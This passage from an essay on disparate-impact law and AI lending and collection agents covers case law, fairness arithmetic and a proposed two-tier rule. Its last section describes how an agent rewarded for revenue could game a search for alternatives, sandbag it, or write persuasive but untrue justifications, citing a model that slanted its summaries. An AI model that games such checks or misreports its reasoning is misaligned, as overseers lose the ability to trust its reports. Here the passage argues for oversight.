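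The formula also never puts the lower limit above zero or the upper limit below it, because P_A and P_B cannot add up to more than 1. So the records can rule out an extreme direct gap, but they can never prove by themselves that a direct gap exists or that none does. The two theorems therefore differ less in practice than they seem to.

The limit applies to people who can only observe the agent's decisions. An auditor who reruns the agent with a different name can see decisions that records of real cases don't contain. This is enough to measure the name's direct effect on the decision, though not to establish counterfactual fairness. A regulator enforcing a ban on certain reasons therefore needs the right to run the agent with the same prompt and context that the bank uses. The regulator probably also needs the right to examine the agent's activations to detect proxies hidden in free text.

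## What should count as necessity for an AI agent

An auditor may examine the lending agent thoroughly and find no sign that it responds to race, even though it approves 80 percent of applicants in one group and 50 percent in the other. Under a rule on outcomes, the bank then has to justify the gap. Congress left business necessity undefined, so what counts as a justification depends mostly on which proof courts have accepted or rejected.

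### How courts test a justification

The most detailed example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). Until 1964, Albemarle openly reserved the skilled jobs at its paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, for white workers. It then let Black workers transfer to those jobs if they passed two general ability tests, which few did. The company didn't require white workers already in senior jobs to pass the tests, and some of them couldn't.

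Four months before the trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist to prove that the tests were related to the work. He spent half a day at the mill and designed a study, which plant officials carried out without him. They compared the test scores of 105 employees, in ten groups of jobs, with rankings by the employees' supervisors. One test correlated with the rankings to a statistically significant degree in three groups, and the other did in seven. But applicants had to pass both tests, and the combination correlated significantly in only two groups.

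The Court found four faults in the study:

- Evidence from some jobs did not justify using the tests for others, because nobody had analysed what skills the jobs required.
- The company had asked supervisors only which employees "did a better job", so there was no way to know what they were rating.
- Most of the jobs in the study were near the top of the ladder, while applicants started near the bottom.
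- The study covered experienced workers, 101 of them white, whereas the applicants were younger, largely inexperienced and often not white.

A bank could easily repeat these mistakes with a model. If it tests its agent on car loans, it learns little about how the agent handles mortgages. If it trains the agent on loan officers' old ratings, accuracy measures only how well the agent matches those ratings, whatever the officers were judging. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a lender sees repayments only from people it approved, so it cannot directly measure the model's accuracy on all applicants.

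In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court required much less of employers. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* concerned Alaskan salmon canneries where nonwhite workers held most of the unskilled cannery jobs and white workers held most of the better-paid jobs. The majority held that a practice had to serve the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way" but did not have to be essential. It feared that few employers could pass a stricter test and that many would adopt racial quotas to avoid one. Any alternative the worker proposed had to be equally effective, taking its cost into account.

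Congress reversed much of this two years later in the *Civil Rights Act of 1991* (1991, EEOC copy), which found that *Wards Cove* had weakened civil rights protections. The Act returned the burden of persuasion to the employer and adopted the concept of business necessity from *Griggs* and the Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*. For alternatives, it referred courts to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the *Wards Cove* decision. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) explains that this earlier law was unclear too. Courts still disagree about whether an alternative must work equally well or only comparably well, and about how much extra cost an employer has to accept.

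European Union law uses a proportionality test for indirect discrimination. The defendant must prove that its rule pursues a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. Courts can then ask whether the harm is out of proportion to the aim. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district to stop tampering, but at about head height in other districts. The EU's Court of Justice told the Bulgarian court that even if nothing else would stop the tampering, it had to weigh that aim against the stigma and customers' difficulty in reading their own meters. Under Title VII, by contrast, the employer wins if the practice is necessary and nobody can offer a better one, however large the disparity.

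### When accuracy is the justification

A bank will usually defend its agent by saying that the agent predicts default accurately. If a court asks for nothing more, Pauline Kim seems right to worry that almost any competently built model would pass.

Banks and colleagues add that AI can reverse the relation between accuracy and fairness that courts assumed in the early cases. Duke Power's diploma rule kept out Black workers who could have done the job, so dropping it was likely to improve selection and reduce the disparity. With a more capable model, the disparity may grow as selection becomes more accurate.

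Suppose again that 80 of 100 people in group 1 and 60 of 100 people in group 2 would repay a loan. The agent judges a share q of them correctly, and this share is the same in both groups, for people who would repay and for people who would default. The gap in approval rates is then

(2q − 1) × (0.8 − 0.6).

| Share judged correctly | Approved, group 1 / group 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% / 50% | 1.00 |
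| 70% | 62% / 54% | 0.87 |
| 90% | 74% / 58% | 0.78 |
| 100% | 80% / 60% | 0.75 |

The agent falls below the four-fifths line because it gets better at its job. The table doesn't show why fewer people in group 2 would repay, and past discrimination may well be the reason.

Accuracy also depends on what the bank chooses to predict. Black and colleagues mention models for selecting tax returns to audit, which had a smaller disparate impact when they predicted how much money an audit would bring in rather than whether there was any fraud. Neither version is simply more accurate, because they predict different things. Black and colleagues therefore want firms to justify their measure of performance as well. Otherwise a bank could keep adding requirements until only its existing model met them.

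### Many models with the same accuracy

If accuracy justifies a model, it equally justifies every other model that is just as accurate. There are usually many such models, a situation researchers call model multiplicity.

Suppose five men and five women apply for loans, and three of each would repay. One model approves all three men who would repay, one man who wouldn't, and two of the women who would. Another approves two of the men who would repay, one man who wouldn't, and all three women who would. Both models approve six people and are right about eight of the ten. But the first approves 80 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women, while the second approves 60 percent of each. There are 45 ways to make two mistakes about ten people, and training that rewards only accuracy doesn't favor the ones with less disparity.

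Black and colleagues conclude that a model is not "necessary" if reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate one with less disparate impact. They would require firms to search for such a model before using their own, and to prove in court that they had searched. An applicant could still win by finding a model that the firm had missed.

There is some precedent for this. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* that an employer claiming necessity had to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court then mentioned in passing that a worker could propose an alternative, and that became the usual procedure. But the Court never rejected the *Lorillard* approach, and in 2006 another appeals court still treated the lack of alternatives as part of the employer's burden.

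The practical argument is probably stronger than the historical one. Developers already compare the accuracy of many versions of a model, so comparing their disparities too adds little work. A rejected applicant has neither the model nor the data needed to make that comparison.

Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, agreed to let an independent monitor do this kind of search. The monitor found that the model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than white ones. It then tried every subset of the model's inputs and adjusted the training settings. It counted an alternative as equally good if its performance fell within the range of uncertainty around Upstart's own performance measure, and found several such models with less disparity. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. The work took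 most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative.

The Upstart case supports the claim that alternatives exist, but it also suggests that parties will next argue about what "equally accurate" means. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 reading of Title VII, a worker loses if the effectiveness of an alternative is reasonably debatable. Upstart would probably have won under that standard, since it and the monitor disagreed about whether an alternative was effective. Several regulators had told firms to search for alternatives, and Laufer and colleagues cite guidance from New Jersey's attorney general as recent as January 2025. The federal retreat from disparate impact has removed most of the federal pressure to search.

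For a search to be reasonable, Black and colleagues would expect a firm to make any change that pays for itself, to follow methods that independent research has shown to work, and to spend more when the disparity is larger. They would not let the firm count money it has already spent on the old model.

### What a search can find

Laufer and colleagues accept the general idea but show that it needs a careful definition. Suppose an applicant sues and offers the court a rule that approves everyone in the bank's old records who repaid and everyone who has applied since. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no disparity among the new applicants, but it is useless for lending. Any test that relies only on measured results has this problem, because a sufficiently flexible model can fit whatever data the court has.

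Developers normally catch such models by testing them on data kept out of training, but in a lawsuit both sides may already have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that a reasonable person would *project* to be at least as accurate on future applicants, with significantly less disparity. A court judging this should consider more than numbers and be suspicious, for example, if an applicant proposes a huge neural network to replace a simple formula.

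They then consider the excuse that accuracy makes a disparity unavoidable. Let a be the share of people who would repay whom the lender approves, b the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves, and λ the weight on approving defaulters. The lender's utility is a − λb. If group 1 has the higher repayment rate, a lender with no gap can match any utility up to

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (p₁ − p₂),

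where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would repay and default, and p₁ and p₂ are the groups' repayment rates. In the example with 80 and 60 reliable borrowers, and λ = 1,

U* = 1 − (100/140) × 0.2 ≈ 0.86.

An agent that judges 90 percent of people correctly has a utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This is below the threshold, so some lender with no gap does at least as well.

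That lender, however, refuses 20 people in group 1 who would have repaid and makes no other mistakes. Nobody could build it without knowing the future, and refusing those 20 people to even out the numbers looks very much like disparate treatment. Laufer and colleagues note that the theorem does not make such models available or easy to find. It refutes only the argument that the arithmetic rules out any alternative.

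The difficulty of finding the least disparate model is also a poor excuse for not searching, if the law ignores trivial improvements. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a less disparate model with the same utility exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But getting close to the least disparate model is much easier, at least for a firm that knows everything about the population.

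To see what a simple search achieves, they trained 10,000 versions of each of several models by resampling the training data or changing the random seed. They drew up to 100 versions at a time, picked the one with the smallest gap on a separate set of data, and tested that version on a third set. The two datasets were Adult, which involves predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, and German Credit, which involves predicting who is creditworthy.

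| Data and model | Change in gap (percentage points) | Change in utility | How often the pick had the smallest gap on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Adult, logistic regression | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Adult, random forest, resampled | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |
| Adult, random forest, new seed | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |
| German Credit, all four searches | −1.4 to +0.2 (none significant) | none significant | 0.4% to 1.8% |

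On the Adult dataset, the search reduced every gap, and for the random forests it also raised utility. But the reductions were small, and one came with a real drawback. On German Credit, a much smaller dataset with little initial disparity, the search picked the best of 100 models about as often as a random choice would. A search designed to reduce disparity directly might do better, though it would raise the legal problems that come with training on race.

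The last column matters for liability because a bank that searches in good faith will often discard a model that later turns out to have less disparity than the one it kept. Black and colleagues would let an applicant use a rejected model as evidence that the bank refused an alternative. Laufer and colleagues think it may be unwise to punish firms for discarding such a model. One compromise is to judge the bank's conduct by what its test data showed at the time, and use later data only to decide which model it should use in future. Laufer and colleagues describe both uses of the data but leave courts to choose between them.

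### A rule with two tiers

The law and the experiments suggest a two-tier rule for agents, with one tier banned and the other allowed under conditions. No court, statute or study has proposed this rule.

The banned tier lists channels that the agent may not use, however large the gain, just as an employer may not defend intentional race discrimination as necessary. For the lending agent, the list would include race, any variable to the extent that its usefulness comes from revealing race, false statements, and fear beyond what the plain facts would cause. The conditional tier covers any other practice that causes a measurable harm. The bank may keep such a practice if it proves that the practice is necessary and that a reasonable search found no less harmful way to achieve the same purpose.

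A regulator should write the list and keep it short. A channel belongs on it only if no benefit could excuse using it and a test can tell it apart from permitted channels. It also helps if the agent can do its job some other way, since language models seem to break written bans more often when obeying would make them fail at their task.

The burden of proof should differ between the tiers. The challenger should have to prove that the bank's agent used a banned channel, because the bank has no defence once that is proved. But the bank should have to run the tests and hand over the results, since nobody else has the data. In the conditional tier, the bank should carry the burden of persuasion, as employers have since 1991. A bank that kept no records or never searched would therefore lose.

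### The postcode

The challenger starts with the approval rates of 80 and 50 percent, which are far enough apart to require an explanation. The bank then trains a second model with race as an added input (estimated if the bank has no records). If the postcode turns out to be a stand-in for race, the practice is banned, no matter how many defaults it prevented.

If the postcode keeps its weight, or the result is unclear, the case moves to the conditional tier. The bank then has to show that the postcode improves predictions for this kind of loan and the kind of people who apply for it. Its old records aren't enough, so it would have to lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, then wait to see whether they repay.

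Suppose it does so and compares three models, all of which use income and credit history and approve the same number of people. The groups are equal in size, and the repayment rates are accurate to within 0.3 points. The numbers are invented.

| Additional input | Approved, group A / group B | Ratio | Repaid, of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 80% / 50% | 0.63 | 93.0% |
| None | 73% / 57% | 0.78 | 91.5% |
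| Record of rent payments | 71% / 59% | 0.83 | 92.9% |

The bank would lose 1.5 points if it simply deleted the postcode, so the postcode is useful. But rent records work about as well and produce a much smaller gap, so the postcode is not necessary. The bank could still argue that rent records are too expensive to collect. It would need to show what they cost, and the size of the gap would be a reason to expect it to pay more.

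The case is harder if rent records don't exist. For every 1,000 applications, the bank makes 650 loans. Using the postcode prevents about ten defaults but moves 35 loans from group B to group A. Under the American test the bank would probably keep the postcode, because no alternative serves it as well. A court applying the EU test could still ask whether preventing ten defaults is worth the harm to group B. The conditional tier should probably include this question, because otherwise a tiny gain would justify any disparity whenever the search for an alternative failed. Somebody would have to decide how many defaults are too many, but a regulator can at least do that openly.

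### The letters

The threat of arrest brings in $60 more per borrower than the standard reminder, so the bank would gain $600,000 by sending it to all 10,000 borrowers in arrears. That gain is irrelevant, because the threat is false and false statements are in the banned tier. To show that the threat is false, a challenger needs only the letter and the law on unpaid debts.

A letter can also frighten people without saying anything false. Suppose the agent writes, "Think about what this could do to your family." To test this sentence, the bank sends some borrowers a plain notice with the amount due, the date and the real consequences of not paying, sends others the same notice with the sentence added, and then surveys both groups. If the sentence brings in more money and frightens borrowers more but doesn't help them understand their position, it probably works by frightening them, and the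 challenger has proved the use of a banned channel. The test does some harm to borrowers, so it should be small and someone outside the bank should approve it.

The plain notice will also frighten some people, particularly those who could lose their home. This fear belongs in the conditional tier. The bank can show need fairly easily, since borrowers have to know what will happen to avoid it. It must also show that it tried calmer wording and that fewer borrowers understood it.

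The bold red type from the earlier example is a closer case. At full boldness it brought in an extra $20 per borrower, none of it through fear, so the agent is not using a banned channel. But the bank still has to justify the fear the type causes. Suppose a phone notification brings in an extra $19, with a margin of error of $2, and causes no additional fear. Red type then fails for the same reason as the postcode. Red type also fails if the bank never tried a notification or any other alternative.

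### Why the agent should not judge its own necessity

An agent should not decide when a harmful practice is necessary, even though letting it do so would take less work. It has the borrower's file, can compare thousands of letters and could write a justification for each one, but its training rewards it for money collected. This gives it the same conflict of interest as Albemarle's managers. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that plant officials had run the validation study themselves, shortly before trial and without neutral supervision, and wrote that such studies "must be examined with great care".

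The agent would also control the search. Suppose that one in five possible alternatives to red type would work just as well. If the agent tries three at random, the chance that it finds none of them is

0.8³ ≈ 0.51,

but if it tries twenty, the chance is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01.

An agent's report that it found no workable alternative is therefore weak evidence after three attempts and strong evidence after twenty. An agent that earns more with red type can gain by stopping early or by choosing alternatives likely to fail, so someone else should decide which alternatives it tries and how many.

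A written justification from the agent would add little, because the neutral reasons models gave in the résumé experiments did not show what had changed their decisions. If training also rewarded justifications that a reviewer accepted, the agent would learn to write persuasive ones, whether or not they were true, much as the model in the MONA experiment learned to slant its summaries.

Letting the agent invoke a necessity exception would also weaken the banned tier. The agent would have most reason to invoke the exception when the permitted methods had failed, which is when a ban is supposed to hold. Whoever wrote the ban should write any exceptions in advance, just as Congress, not employers, wrote the occupational-qualification exception in Title VII.

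The agent can still propose gentler letters, run approved trials and stop to ask when nothing permitted seems to work. People outside the collections department should then decide, and because they can't review millions of letters, they would have to approve types of letter. Each approval should cover a particular version of the agent and a particular kind of loan, and should lapse when either changes. Albemarle lost partly because it had used evidence about some jobs to defend its tests for others, and a bank would be doing the same if it relied on last year's trial to defend an agent it has since retrained.
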